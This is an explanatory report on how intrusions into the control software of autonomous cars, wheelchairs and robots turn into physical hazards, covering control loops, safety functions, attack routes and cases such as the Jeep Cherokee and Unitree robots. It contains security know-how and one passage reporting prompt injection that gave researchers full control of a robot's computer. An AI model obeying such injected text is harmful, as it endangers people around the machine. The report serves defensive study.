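# How compromised control software in autonomous vehicles and robots leads to physical hazard

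## The control loop, its safety functions and what an intrusion changes

Autonomous vehicles and robots sense their surroundings and move through them under software control, with little or no human steering. The software controls their speed, braking and steering, so an intrusion (unauthorised access to a machine's software, data or networks) can lead to physical injury. For example, the software on a pavement delivery robot might cap its speed at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walk. If an intruder changes the stored cap to 3 metres per second, the cameras and motors still work as before, but the robot can hit a child or a shop window at twice the speed its makers planned for.

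That robot is invented, but its parts are real. In March 2026 two delivery robots from different companies drove into glass bus shelters in Chicago (GRASP Lab, *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*, 2026). Neither crash was an attack. One of the companies, Serve Robotics, responded with a software update that slows its robots near shelters, which means that somebody can change such a machine's speed limit after it is on the street.

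Researchers have shown that an intruder can override a powered wheelchair's safety limits. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Expose WHILL Wheelchair Safety Risks via Remote Hacking* reports that the security firm QED Secure Solutions took over a chair made by the Japanese company WHILL, disabled its safety features and drove it faster than its remote control should allow. The affected models accepted Bluetooth connections without checking who was connecting, and the US vulnerability database entry, NIST's *CVE-2025-14346 Detail* (2026), lists overriding speed restrictions among the results. According to *WHILL Model C2 Electric Wheelchairs and Model F Power Chairs* (2025), an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), WHILL deployed fixes on 29 December 2025. One stops the mobile app from making unauthorised changes to the chair's speed profiles. None of the fixes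 listed in that first version of the advisory adds authentication to the Bluetooth link itself, and QED told SecurityWeek that it had not received the update and could not check it. CISA knew of no public exploitation when it first published the advisory, which it revised in March (CISA, 2026).

### The control loop

Such a machine runs a control loop, a cycle in which it measures its state, computes a command and acts on the world, many times a second. On the delivery robot, sensors such as cameras and wheel-speed counters produce readings. A state estimator combines them to estimate where the robot is, how fast it is moving and what is nearby. A planner picks a path and a target speed no higher than the cap. The controller compares that target, the setpoint, with the measured speed and works out how much current to send to the motors. The motors are the actuators, the devices that turn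 a command into motion or force. As the robot moves, the readings change and the cycle repeats. The term "control layer" means all the software and networks that turn the goal ("take this meal to that door") into motor commands.

Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues (2022) describe the same cycle for a car in *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System*. In cycle *t* the system estimates the physical state *x*ₜ, such as the car's speed and its distance to the car in front, and chooses an action *u*ₜ, such as accelerating or steering left. A low-level controller translates the action into throttle, brake or steering commands. The actuators carry these out, which puts the car in a new state *x*ₜ₊₁. In their simulations a cycle takes about ten milliseconds. They call a sequence of actions unsafe if carrying it out, from the states the car is actually in, eventually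 leads to a hazardous state. Whether a command is dangerous therefore depends on the car's state. Accelerating, for example, is fine on an empty road but dangerous when a slower car is less than two seconds ahead.

The pavement robot's planner uses the altered speed cap, and every step after it works correctly on a wrong number. A robot at speed *v* that needs a time *τ* to react and can brake at a rate *a* travels *d* = *vτ* + *v*²/2*a* before it stops. With half a second to react and braking at 1.5 metres per second squared (illustrative figures), it needs 1.5 metres to stop from the old top speed and 4.5 metres from the new one. Doubling the top speed also quadruples the robot's energy in a collision at full speed. How much harm results depends on the design. A planner that computes its stopping distance from the measured speed will brake earlier and offset much of the increase, while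 one with a fixed 1.5-metre clearance will not. Neither can stop the robot in time from the new top speed if the sensors first detect a pane of clean glass two metres away.

### Hazards and the time left to act

A hazard is a state of the machine that will cause harm if nothing intervenes, such as a robot moving at 3 metres per second towards a person two metres away. The harm is the collision, which may still be avoided. Zhou and colleagues count three hazards for a car: following too closely, coming to a complete stop with no car ahead, and leaving the lane. In their main experiment, 641 of 1,201 hazards led to accidents.

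Time to hazard is the time from a false command taking effect to the point after which harm can no longer be avoided. Zhou and colleagues measure to a slightly different point, when the vehicle enters the hazardous state, but they also treat the interval as the time available for someone or something to notice and react. They compare it with an average human reaction time of 2.5 seconds. When a false command made the simulated car accelerate, the hazard occurred after 3.3 seconds on average. A simulated alert driver prevented 83% of those hazards, although the sudden braking created new ones in up to two-thirds of the runs. False steering commands produced hazards in about 1.6 seconds or less, and the driver prevented none of them.

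Whoever reacts has to bring the machine to a safe state, in which it no longer endangers anybody. For the delivery robot, that simply means standing still with its brakes on, out of the way. A safe state is harder to define for a car, because a full stop in a moving lane is itself a hazard. Engineers therefore also use the term minimal risk condition for the stable state a system falls back to when it can no longer do its job safely. A car that has lost a sensor might pull over to the hard shoulder and switch on its warning lights. Some risk remains there, but the car can reach the shoulder using the parts that still work.

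A driver on board can serve as the fallback. Hamad, Prehofer and colleagues point out in *Cybersecurity Challenges of Autonomous Systems* that an autonomous system has no human operator to compensate for a malfunction in real time. Remote staff only partly make up for this. Serve and Coco Robotics, the other company in the Chicago crashes, both employ people who watch the robots and can step in. Coco attributed its crash partly to a remote operator who chose to drive through the shelter.

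### Safety functions

A safety function exists only to bring the machine to a safe state or keep it there. On the delivery robot, it might be a speed monitor that cuts motor power above 1.6 metres per second. The monitor plays no part in planning or delivery and almost never has to act.

Engineers keep safety functions separate from ordinary control partly because a small, single-purpose function is easier to test exhaustively than a planner and can stay unchanged while the rest of the software is updated. The most important reason here is to avoid common-cause failure, where one cause disables several supposedly independent parts at once. If the speed monitor reads its threshold from the same settings file as the planner, an intruder who raises the limit in that file changes both, and the monitor lets the robot run. If the monitor has its own wheel sensor, its own processor and a threshold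 that no network message can alter, it stops the robot despite the same intrusion. The WHILL researchers could switch off the chair's safety features with the access they had already gained, which suggests that those features were not separate in this sense.

The protection a safety check gives depends on where it sits and what it tests. OpenPilot, the open-source driver assistance software that Zhou and colleagues studied, limits acceleration to 2 metres per second squared and braking to 3.5. It also limits steering so that the driver has about a second before the car significantly leaves its path. Some of these limits sit in a separate adapter between the software and the car's own network. Zhou and colleagues note that an intruder might disable the adapter's checks or introduce false commands at a point beyond them. Every command in their most effective attack stayed within the limits,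 but the sequence was unsafe. They recommend automated checks at the last stage of computation before the actuators.

### Safety, security and the worst moment

Safety means freedom from physical harm, whatever the cause, while security means protection against deliberate interference. A worn brake pad is a safety problem, a stolen customer database is a security problem, and the altered speed cap is both.

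Official usage is a little different. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance for operators of industrial plant from CISA and eight partner agencies, uses safety to mean physical safety and security to mean the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Another convention separates the two by cause. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and autonomous vehicles, describes a traditional division in which safety deals with random faults and unintended interactions, and security deals with adversaries. The survey adds that this division no longer works well, because a false laser signal and an unlucky reflection can cause the same failure of perception and the same crash. Under the division by cause, only the crash caused by the reflection would count as a safety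 matter.

Still, the split by cause shaped the engineering. According to Feng and colleagues, functional safety, whose standards include IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems and ISO 10218 for industrial robots, developed to address random hardware failures and systematic faults, meaning mistakes built into a design. For hardware the method is partly statistical. Engineers can measure the rates at which parts fail, and if three independent sensors each miss an obstacle one time in a thousand, all three miss it together one time in a billion. That calculation is valid only if the sensors fail independently. Serve's robots rely on three internal sensors to cover for one another, and in Chicago all three failed at once. The company's account does not establish a single cause, though glass that was hard to see is an obvious candidate.

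An intruder can deliberately cause failures that would otherwise happen only by bad luck. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, distinguishes programming "Murphy's computer", which has to withstand random errors, from programming "Satan's computer", Anderson and Roger Needham's phrase for one where an intelligent adversary works to make things fail in the worst way at the worst time. Bench tests cannot measure the rate of such failures. For a long time it was also reasonable to leave them out of safety analysis, because a robot arm in a locked factory with no outside connection had few opponents to fear beyond the people in the room. When Schneier was writing, most devices outside computing still stood alone or on private networks, and he described their connection to the internet as a wave just beginning. Robot safety standards are now catching up. ANSI,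 the US standards institute, lists cybersecurity requirements among the additions in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, which replaced the 2011 edition.

*A Formal Approach to Cyber-Physical Attacks* (2016) gives a theoretical reason to expect that an attack's timing greatly affects how much harm it does. A machine's physical state changes continuously, and some states are more vulnerable than others, so the same interference can be harmless in one interval and serious in the next. Zhou and colleagues tested the effect in a simulator, with a car at 60 miles per hour closing on a slower one. False commands that started at a random time and lasted a random 0.5 to 2.5 seconds led to a hazard in 39.8% of 14,400 runs. When the attack software adjusted the start, duration and size of the false commands to the traffic, 83.4% of 1,440 runs led to a hazard, and almost none of those hazards set off an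 alert.

The study's other results suggest that timing does not explain the whole difference. Attacks with a well-chosen start but a random duration did worse (26.9%) than fully random attacks. To work, false acceleration had to begin within a certain window and then last long enough. Outside that window, duration made no difference. The well-chosen commands were also milder than the random ones, which is presumably why they set off so few alerts. An attacker's advantage over a random fault is therefore the ability to meet several conditions at once, which a random fault does only occasionally.

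The 83% is not a reliable estimate for cars on the road, because it comes from one version of one program, tested in four similar scenarios without the adapter's checks or the automatic emergency braking that a real car may have. The gap between random and chosen interference is the more useful finding, and it counts against any safety case that considers only random faults.

### Rule-based and learned controllers

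How an intruder can alter a controller depends on its form, and there are two broad forms. In a rule-based controller, engineers write the behaviour as explicit logic or equations. The standard industrial example is ladder logic, a notation modelled on relay circuits, in which one line might mean "if the tank pressure passes this value, open the relief valve". CISA and its partners treat ladder logic as rule-based, along with a class of safety instrumented systems, which are separate systems that shut down industrial plant.

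In a learned controller, the behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data or found by trial and error. A vision-language-action model, for example, takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary words and outputs robot movements. No line of its code corresponds to "slow down near people", even if it reliably does so. An engineer who suspects tampering can read a ladder-logic program and compare it with the drawings, but millions of altered parameters look much like the originals.

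Real machines combine machine learning with conventional control. OpenPilot uses machine learning to perceive the road, and planning and control algorithms downstream set throttle, brakes and steering. CISA and its partners report that some modern industrial controllers also run small pre-trained models for tasks such as spotting anomalies or maintaining a known safe state. They say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants, and they want any process that relies on AI to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control.

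### Four layers of an autonomous machine

The control loop shows the order in which things happen. Feng and colleagues divide the machine into four layers, which helps show where an intruder might be. The table lists their layers for a self-driving car and adds where the delivery robot's speed limit could be in each one.

| Layer | In a self-driving car | The delivery robot's speed limit |
|---|---|---|
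| 1. Physical interaction | Cameras, laser scanners, radar, positioning sensors; steering, braking and drive actuators | A cap inside the motor drive |
| 2. System and middleware | Operating systems, device drivers, and the software that passes messages between components | The speed setpoint in a message on its way to the motors |
| 3. Algorithm and decision | Localisation, perception, prediction, planning, motion control | The cap the planner works with |
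| 4. Cloud-edge and data | Online maps and models, fleet data, remote diagnostics, over-the-air updates | A limit for each district, sent out by the operator |

Feng and colleagues do not claim that this four-layer division is the only sensible one. Hamad and colleagues use five layers, with a separate one for the network, partly because the standard vehicle bus, the wiring that carries messages between a car's computers, does not check who sent a message. Four layers are enough to show why the position of an intrusion matters, however the intruder got in.

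A false limit at layer 4 reaches the robot through the same channel as a genuine one, so the planner has no basis for rejecting it. In one of the survey's examples, the attack starts at layer 2, where a false speed setpoint enters the message traffic and pushes an actuator beyond its safe range. The false message bypasses the planner, so this can happen even when the planner is intact and its cap is correct. A cap inside the motor drive still works in both cases, provided no software in the layers above can rewrite it.

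## How intruders reach control software in vehicles and robots

An intruder who wants to raise the delivery robot's speed cap first needs a connection to the software that holds it. Few of the known ways to get one require touching the machine. In December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a database of publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), intruders could use 897 of the 1,134 assessed flaws over a network or from nearby, and only 8 required contact with the hardware. The database includes only flaws that researchers looked for and reported, and they may look at wireless links first because those are easy to test. Of the 255 flaws specific to robots, 127 had a confirmed fix.

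### Routes from outside

Remote services and mobile links connect a vehicle or robot to its maker or operator over the internet or the phone network. They carry fleet commands, maps, diagnostics and data exchanged with the owner's phone app. An intruder who gets into such a service can do whatever it lets a genuine operator do, from any distance.

Shark's robot vacuums used digital certificates to identify themselves to the cloud service of their maker, SharkNinja. The certificates had such broad permissions that one taken from a single vacuum could be used to send commands to others in the same cloud region. The researcher who found this bought two vacuums and took remote control of the second. SharkNinja changed its cloud service, and the researcher recorded the flaw as fixed on 20 July 2026, as Modern Robotics & A.I. reports.

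A false instruction from the cloud still has to pass through the machine's own software before it reaches the wheels. An intruder who could reach only a delivery robot's ordering service could send the robot on a false errand, but it would still steer around pedestrians.

Short-range radio includes Bluetooth, Wi-Fi, wireless keys and tyre-pressure sensors. *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, by Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues, puts the working distance at 5 to 300 metres, depending on the channel. Bluetooth in a car normally reaches about 10 metres, though amplifiers and directional antennas extend that. The intruder therefore has to be close, and usually has to get past pairing, the step in which two devices agree to connect.

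The WHILL wheelchairs had no such check, and their Bluetooth link carried driving commands, so little prevented an intruder from controlling the motors. A reader's comment under Schneier's *Hacking Wheelchairs over Bluetooth* (2026) quotes SecurityWeek's account of a video in which a researcher drives a chair off a flight of stairs at high speed. Other radio flaws give an intruder much less control. Anyone within radio range could switch off a Unitree Go1 robot dog without authentication, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2022-2675* (2022) lists no fix from the maker.

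An intruder who controls a machine's update channel can replace the controller and its built-in checks, and the change survives a restart. The main barrier is a signature check, which verifies that an update comes from the machine's maker. According to *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, an attacker could obtain the key material that protected Unitree's firmware, so a robot might accept altered firmware as genuine. On 26 February 2026, the flaw appeared to be unfixed in every current Unitree product, though nobody had publicly documented a way to insert altered firmware into the update process. If altered firmware were installed, only the parts it could not rewrite would still protect people.

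Intruders can get in through third-party software because much of the code in a car or robot comes from suppliers, and the maker may not know everything it does. Checkoway and colleagues examined a car whose media player would install new firmware from a specially prepared disc. The carmaker did not use this method for its updates, and the researchers believed it was left over in the supplier's code. The car's Bluetooth unit used a popular off-the-shelf package, and the researchers found the likely flaws in the custom code that connected the package to the rest of the unit.

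Language-model assistants are a new kind of supplier component that intruders can compromise. Qu, Xu and Xiao, in *Skynet Starter Kit*, a conference talk on Unitree robots, report that they gained full control of a robot's computer through prompt injection, feeding an AI system text or speech that it follows as an instruction. Eslami and Yu (2025), in *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles*, propose a design for cars in which the assistant can only suggest a manoeuvre and a fixed, rule-based check decides whether to pass the suggestion on. Without a barrier of this kind, a compromised supplier component can do whatever its connections allow.

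Eslami and Yu point out that forged GPS signals and altered road signs can also mislead a vehicle. These attacks target the sensors without breaching the vehicle's software, so they are not intrusions in the sense used here.

### Internal networks that accept any sender

The Controller Area Network, or CAN bus, is the standard network linking a car's electronic control units (its computers). Foster and Koscher (2015) describe it as a broadcast network designed for reliable, real-time delivery, and note that the law requires carmakers to provide interfaces into it. One such interface is the diagnostic port under the dashboard. Messages on the bus are labeled by subject, such as wheel speed, but not by sender, so a brake unit cannot distinguish a correctly formed command sent by the proper computer from one sent by the radio.

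Most cars have several buses. Industry experts told Checkoway's group that carmakers had often separated them for bandwidth and ease of integration, rather than for security reasons such as keeping the radio away from the brakes. The separation was also incomplete, because some functions need data from both sides. For example, a radio that gets louder as the car speeds up needs speed data. A few control units therefore connect to two buses, and an intruder who alters one of these units can pass messages from one bus to the other. On the car the group studied, control of any unit with access to a bus was enough to compromise the entire vehicle.

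Many robots have a similar weakness in their middleware, the software that carries messages between programs. The Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, uses the Data Distribution Service (DDS) standard for its middleware. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) describes an entry point on the robot's local network that passed messages into DDS without requiring a login.

The Vision 60, a four-legged robot that Ghost Robotics makes for armed forces and security teams, had an open internal Wi-Fi network. Anyone on that network could watch through the robot's cameras, steer it or send it an emergency stop command. Another flaw let an intruder on the local network cut off the real operator and keep them from retaking control. The flaws affect version 5.5.0 of the robot's controller app, and INCIBE's advisory listed no fix when Modern Robotics & A.I. reported on it in December 2026.

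Trust between internal components matters more than any single entry point because it determines what an intruder can do once inside. A manufacturer can fix a Bluetooth flaw, but if the internal network accepts messages from every component, the next flaw in the phone link or media player gives an intruder the same control over the brakes. If the network authenticated senders, an intruder in the media player would need a second flaw to send a brake command. Without authentication, the remaining barriers are the limits built into the receiving unit and any monitoring the manufacturer has added. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tsai, Abrar and Hariri, 2026) recommends checking software integrity and the signals sent to the actuators, because false steering or braking commands can change a vehicle's motion without any obvious sign of tampering.

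### The car experiments of 2010 and 2011

*Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010), by Karl Koscher and colleagues at the University of Washington and another American university, reported the first comprehensive published experiments on a complete car. The researchers connected a computer to the car's internal network, which was enough to control critical components across the vehicle. They could apply or release individual brakes regardless of what the driver did with the pedal, and override the engine's computer control.

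Critics objected that the intruder needed to be inside the car, and that someone who can get inside a car can cut its brake lines. The objection was reasonable, and Checkoway, Koscher and colleagues designed the next study to test it. They took a mid-priced saloon, one of between 100,000 and 200,000 built that model year, and looked for ways to reach the same internal network without touching the car. The table lists the routes they found, with their ratings of scale and effort.

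| Route | What the intruder needs | Cars within reach | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD with false firmware | A disc in each car | Few | Medium |
| CD with an altered song | Someone who plays it in the car | A medium number | Medium to high |
| Workshop diagnostic tool | Access to the workshop's network | Few, or many if the tool itself is altered | Low |
| Bluetooth, through a paired phone | A malicious app on the phone | Many | Low to medium |
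| Bluetooth, without a paired phone | Hours close to the car | Few | Low to medium |
| Phone call to the car | The number of its built-in phone link | Many | Medium to high |

Every one of these routes gave the researchers complete control of the car's systems, partly because they chose not to pursue weaker attacks. The open bus also contributed, because it let them reuse one set of control messages whichever component they had entered through. Only the CD attacks gave the driver anything to notice, such as a cryptic message on the display or an apparently faulty disc.

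Without a paired phone, Checkoway and colleagues had to keep a transmitter near the car until it accepted their device. This took 13.5 hours in one trial, 12.5 hours in another and 15 minutes in a third. They also needed the skill to extract and analyse the software of individual control units, and they bought spare units because failed attempts could ruin them. Their effort ratings apply to specialists who have the same model of car to experiment on. They tested two equivalent cars of a single model and did not assess how far the attacks would carry over to other models.

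An intruder who has altered the workshop tool can reach a car's diagnostic port without going near the car, because a mechanic connects the tool during a normal service. The researchers could make the tool plant software that waited for a set date and time before acting.

### The Jeep Cherokee, 2015

*Adventures in Automotive Networks and Control Units* (IOActive, 2013) describes how the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek manipulated steering, braking and acceleration by sending bus messages from a computer connected to the car. In the summer of 2015 they manipulated the same functions in an unmodified Jeep Cherokee from miles away, over the mobile phone network. A *Wired* journalist, who had agreed to the test, was driving it on a motorway near St Louis.

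Miller and Valasek entered through the car's entertainment system, which had its own mobile connection. The system could not send motion commands directly, but it was connected to a separate chip that could. The chip had no way to reject replacement software, so they replaced its software and used the chip to reach the bus.

The intruders first operated the Jeep's fans, radio and windscreen wipers. Then the accelerator stopped working and the Jeep slowed to a crawl in moving traffic. Later, in a car park, they disabled the brakes at low speed and the car rolled into a ditch. They could turn the steering wheel only when the Jeep was moving slowly in reverse, because the steering unit accepted outside commands only under conditions that suited automatic parking.

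Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles within days and supplied a software update. Sprint, the mobile carrier, blocked the network traffic that the attack depended on, which also protected cars whose owners never installed the update. These repairs closed this way in, but the bus still accepted messages from any component, so an intruder who found another way in could do the same things as before.

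### Unitree robots, 2025 and 2026

Unitree, a Chinese company, sells humanoid and four-legged robots at prices that research laboratories, universities and some police forces can afford. In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up Wi-Fi on the company's Go2 and B2 four-legged robots and its G1 and H1 humanoids. Anyone in Bluetooth range could take complete control of a robot's computer, because the robots all shared the same encryption keys, which Makris had published that July. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes this as the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid that the magazine knew of. The researchers' published demonstration only restarted the robot, so it did not show that an intruder could make the robot move dangerously.

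Unitree was slow to repair the flaw. Makris and Finisterre first contacted the company in May 2025. On 20 July it indicated that a fix might take years, according to the security group AHA!'s disclosure record, *CVE-2025-35027* (2025). Unitree said on 29 September that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon, but on 7 October AHA! confirmed that the recent updates did not address the flaw. Research from 2026 describes a separate key for each robot, so Unitree seems to have later replaced the shared key, at least on the G1. The status of the other three models is unclear.

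Qu and colleagues also found a flaw in Unitree's cloud management service that let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. It is unclear whether Unitree has repaired that flaw, but its cloud was still vulnerable in 2026. The researcher Olivier Laflamme found that the cloud gave a robot's key to any logged-in Unitree account without checking that the account owned the robot. Together with flaws in the robot's Bluetooth software, this let anyone nearby take full control without pairing or a password. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) lists the research and education version, the G1 EDU, as affected up to firmware 1.5.2.

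Laflamme reached the computer that controls walking in the G1, a robot that weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms). Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, quotes his list of what an intruder could do from there, which includes altering the movement software and disabling collision detection. Laflamme listed these as possibilities and did not test them on people. A compromised G1 could also attack other G1s in range, though he tried this on only two robots in one room.

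Unitree responded much better this time, adding the ownership check to its cloud in July 2026, before Laflamme published. The check stopped strangers from obtaining a robot's key, but owners could still recover the keys to their own machines. The flaws in the robot's Bluetooth software remained. At the end of August, The Hacker News could not confirm that any firmware version fixed them (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). According to Modern Robotics & A.I., on 1 September Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0, which reportedly blocks the Bluetooth attack. Laflamme has not checked the fix.

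### AI-assisted intrusion

Skilled people needed months for this kind of work, and AI systems may shorten it. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for abilities such as hacking, reported that its Claude models had found 11 of 21 known historical bugs when simply pointed at the code. The models also found more than a hundred flaws in one component of Linux, the operating system many robots run on. Finding a flaw is only the start of an intrusion, and the software's maintainers can use the same models to find flaws first.

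The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether AI models can complete attacks on simulated networks. The attack on a company network takes 32 steps, and the attack on an industrial plant's control system takes seven. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the company attack in 3 of 10 attempts but had not completed the industrial one. In May it reported that a newer version of the model had also completed the industrial attack in some attempts, reaching the simulated control equipment. Nobody was defending that network, and neither network represented a vehicle or a robot.

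### Attacks outside the laboratory

There seems to be no confirmed public case of an intruder injuring someone by taking over the motion of a car or robot. The known incidents are less serious, and the intruders mostly used remote services. In 2010 a former employee of a car dealership in Austin, Texas, disabled more than 100 customers' cars through a web service that the dealer used when buyers missed payments. The intruder could keep a car from starting but could not stop one already moving, because the service did not allow it. In 2024 strangers took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American cities, drove them around and shouted abuse through their speakers. Ecovacs promised owners a security update that November.

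For carmakers, theft and spying are more immediate concerns than deliberate crashes. Checkoway and colleagues demonstrated both theft and spying on their test car and judged them plausible motives for intruders. Vacuums and wheelchairs have less to steal, and there is little public evidence that intruders have misused them either. Modern Robotics & A.I. found no evidence that criminals had used the Shark flaw.

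The lack of recorded attacks is weak evidence that none have happened. Investigators can recognise an intrusion only if a trace of it remains in the vehicle, and the software that Koscher's group planted in their car in 2010 could erase itself after a crash.

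## How a false command becomes unsafe motion

An intruder inside the control software can alter the control loop at five points: the setpoint, the controller's tuning parameters, the state estimate, the command sent to the actuator, and the limits or status shown to people. The resulting motion depends on which point is altered. Some of this motion produces nothing abnormal in the machine's own data, which makes it the hardest for a monitor or an operator to catch.

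### Five points of tampering

The simplest controller for a machine that has to reach a position and hold it sets the machine's speed to *u* = *K*(*r* − *x̂*), where *r* is the setpoint and *x̂* is the estimate of the true position *x* that the controller receives. The gain *K* is a tuning parameter that sets how strongly the machine responds to a given error.

If the intruder changes the setpoint *r*, as with the delivery robot's raised speed cap, the loop moves the machine to the false value. The error *r* − *x̂* shrinks to zero, and every internal reading looks normal. Only a comparison with something outside the loop, such as the operator's original order or a separate limit in the motor drive, would reveal the fault.

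Changing the gain *K* leaves the target correct but alters how the machine gets there. If the target moves at speed *v*, this simple machine trails it by *v*/*K*, so halving the gain doubles the lag. Raising the gain is usually more dangerous, because sensors and motors take time to respond. With a total delay of *τ*, the loop is stable only while *Kτ* stays below π/2, about 1.57. If the delay is 0.2 seconds, a gain of 2 per second makes *Kτ* 0.4, and the machine settles. A gain of 10 per second makes it 2, and each correction overshoots by more than the last until the machine hits something or reaches the end of its travel.

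Bad tuning shows up in the control loop's data as a growing or oscillating error, but so do wear and ordinary programming mistakes. An engineer who sees a robot arm shake therefore has little reason to suspect an intruder first. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs*, examined 885 bugs from 80 robot software projects. They counted 89 cases of unexpected motion, such as jittering arms, and 42 of conflicts and collisions in simulation or on real robots.

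A false state estimate is harder to spot. If the estimate is *x̂* = *x* + *b*, the controller brings *x̂* to the setpoint *r* and the machine comes to rest at *r* − *b*. The recorded error is then zero, although the machine is off by *b*. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, simulated such errors in OpenPilot by changing the measured distance to the car ahead by 10 metres or more. If the measured gap is longer than the real one, the car will follow too closely. Emergency braking that relies on the same measurement will come late, and the researchers conclude that the braking system needs an independent sensor.

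If the intruder alters the command after it leaves the controller, the estimate stays accurate and the controller acts to reduce the resulting error. Adding a constant *d* to every command leaves the simple machine *d*/*K* away from its target, and a controller that also accumulates past errors would remove this offset. Replacing the command is worse because the controller's corrections never reach the motors. In both cases the machine's data contain a mismatch between the motion ordered and the motion measured, but someone has to build a check to detect it.

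Altered limits and displays may not change a machine's motion for a long time. A raised force limit has no effect until the arm meets an obstacle. A false display can bring a person within the arm's reach even while the control loop works as designed.

### The industrial robot study

Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues (2017), in *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, tried several of these changes on a real ABB IRB 140, a six-axis arm that carries up to 6 kilograms and works inside a cage. They first took over its controller through software flaws, then looked at what that let them do physically. They judged the results against three requirements: the robot should move accurately, it should keep people safe, and its control logic should not damage the robot itself, which they call integrity.

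| Class of tampering | What the intruder changes | Point in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Control loop alteration | Gains, smoothing filters, the stated weight of arm or workpiece, speed limits | Tuning parameters and limits |
| User-perceived robot state alteration | What the operator's handheld panel shows | Status |
| Robot state alteration | The actual operating mode, or an emergency stop built in software | Limits, behind an unchanged display |
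| Production logic tampering | The program for the task | Setpoint |
| Calibration parameters tampering | The reference values for the joint sensors | State estimate |

By their analysis, a false display violates only the safety requirement, while the other four classes can violate all three.

For the accuracy test, the researchers halved one gain on the arm's first joint and programmed a straight horizontal movement. The arm strayed from its normal path by less than 2 millimetres. That is enough to spoil some workpieces, and a slightly displaced weld in a car body could injure someone long after the car is built. The researchers obtained the path from the robot's own position data, so a check that compared this data with the programmed line could have detected the deviation.

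They then changed the text on the operator's handheld panel so that it showed the motors off and the robot in manual mode when the motors were on and the robot was in automatic mode, ready to run a program. An operator who trusted the panel could walk up to an arm that was about to move. The IRB 140's emergency stop still offers some protection because it is wired to a relay board that users cannot reprogram, but the operator has to press it before the arm reaches them.

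ABB's YuMi, a two-armed robot that works beside people without a cage, offers less protection because software on the panel switches it between manual and automatic mode. Quarta and colleagues had no YuMi to test, but they found evidence in its code that an intruder could change the mode unnoticed.

In the integrity test, the researchers prepared calibration values meant to drive the joints past their structural limits, but they did not start the robot. A technician who normally operated it looked at the files and confirmed that the effect would be destructive. The damage to the arm is therefore an expert's prediction, unlike the 2 millimetres, which was measured. The only checks on speed and position that the researchers found were in software, and an intruder could use the same flaws to bypass them.

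ABB confirmed the flaws and patched or mitigated all of them before publication, though according to the paper, some are hard to remove without breaking the controller's startup process. Factories also tend to postpone updates that interrupt production.

Limits stay editable partly because customers want to change them. In a survey by the same researchers, 60% of respondents had customised their robots' safety measures, and about 30% found the defaults too limiting. Only 20 people answered, so the percentages are rough.

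### The time budget

Preventing the harm requires detecting the deviation, deciding what to do, and waiting for the brakes or steering to take effect, all within the time to hazard.

A car 1.9 metres wide, centred in a lane 3.5 metres wide, has 0.8 metres to spare on each side. If a false steering command gives it a constant sideways acceleration *a*, it moves ½*at*² sideways in *t* seconds and crosses the line after √(1.6/*a*) seconds. This takes 1.3 seconds at 1 m/s² and 2.3 seconds at 0.3 m/s². At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s² makes the car follow a curve with a radius of 900 metres, which requires turning the front wheels by less than a fifth of a degree if the tyres do not slip.

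The correction must start a little before the car reaches the line, because the car is already moving sideways and takes time to stop. If the false command accelerates the car sideways at *a* and the correction accelerates it back at *b*, the car stays in its lane only if ½*at*²(1 + *a*/*b*) is at most 0.8 metres, where *t* is the time at which the correction begins. The table assumes a firm correction of 3 m/s² and an automatic monitor that reacts once the car is 0.2 metres off centre, takes 0.1 seconds to decide and waits 0.2 seconds for the steering to respond. The monitor's figures are made up but plausible.

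| Seconds after the false command takes effect | At 1 m/s² | At 0.3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic correction begins | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Last moment for a correction to keep the car in its lane | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Car crosses the line if nobody acts | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Average driver begins to correct | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The monitor succeeds in both cases, but at the higher acceleration it has less than 0.2 seconds to spare. A tighter threshold would leave more time but cause false alarms, because cars don't always stay well within their lane in normal driving. In the simulations by Zhou and colleagues, OpenPilot touched or crossed lane lines about once every two seconds with no attack. Like emergency braking, the monitor needs its own measurement, in this case of the car's position in the lane.

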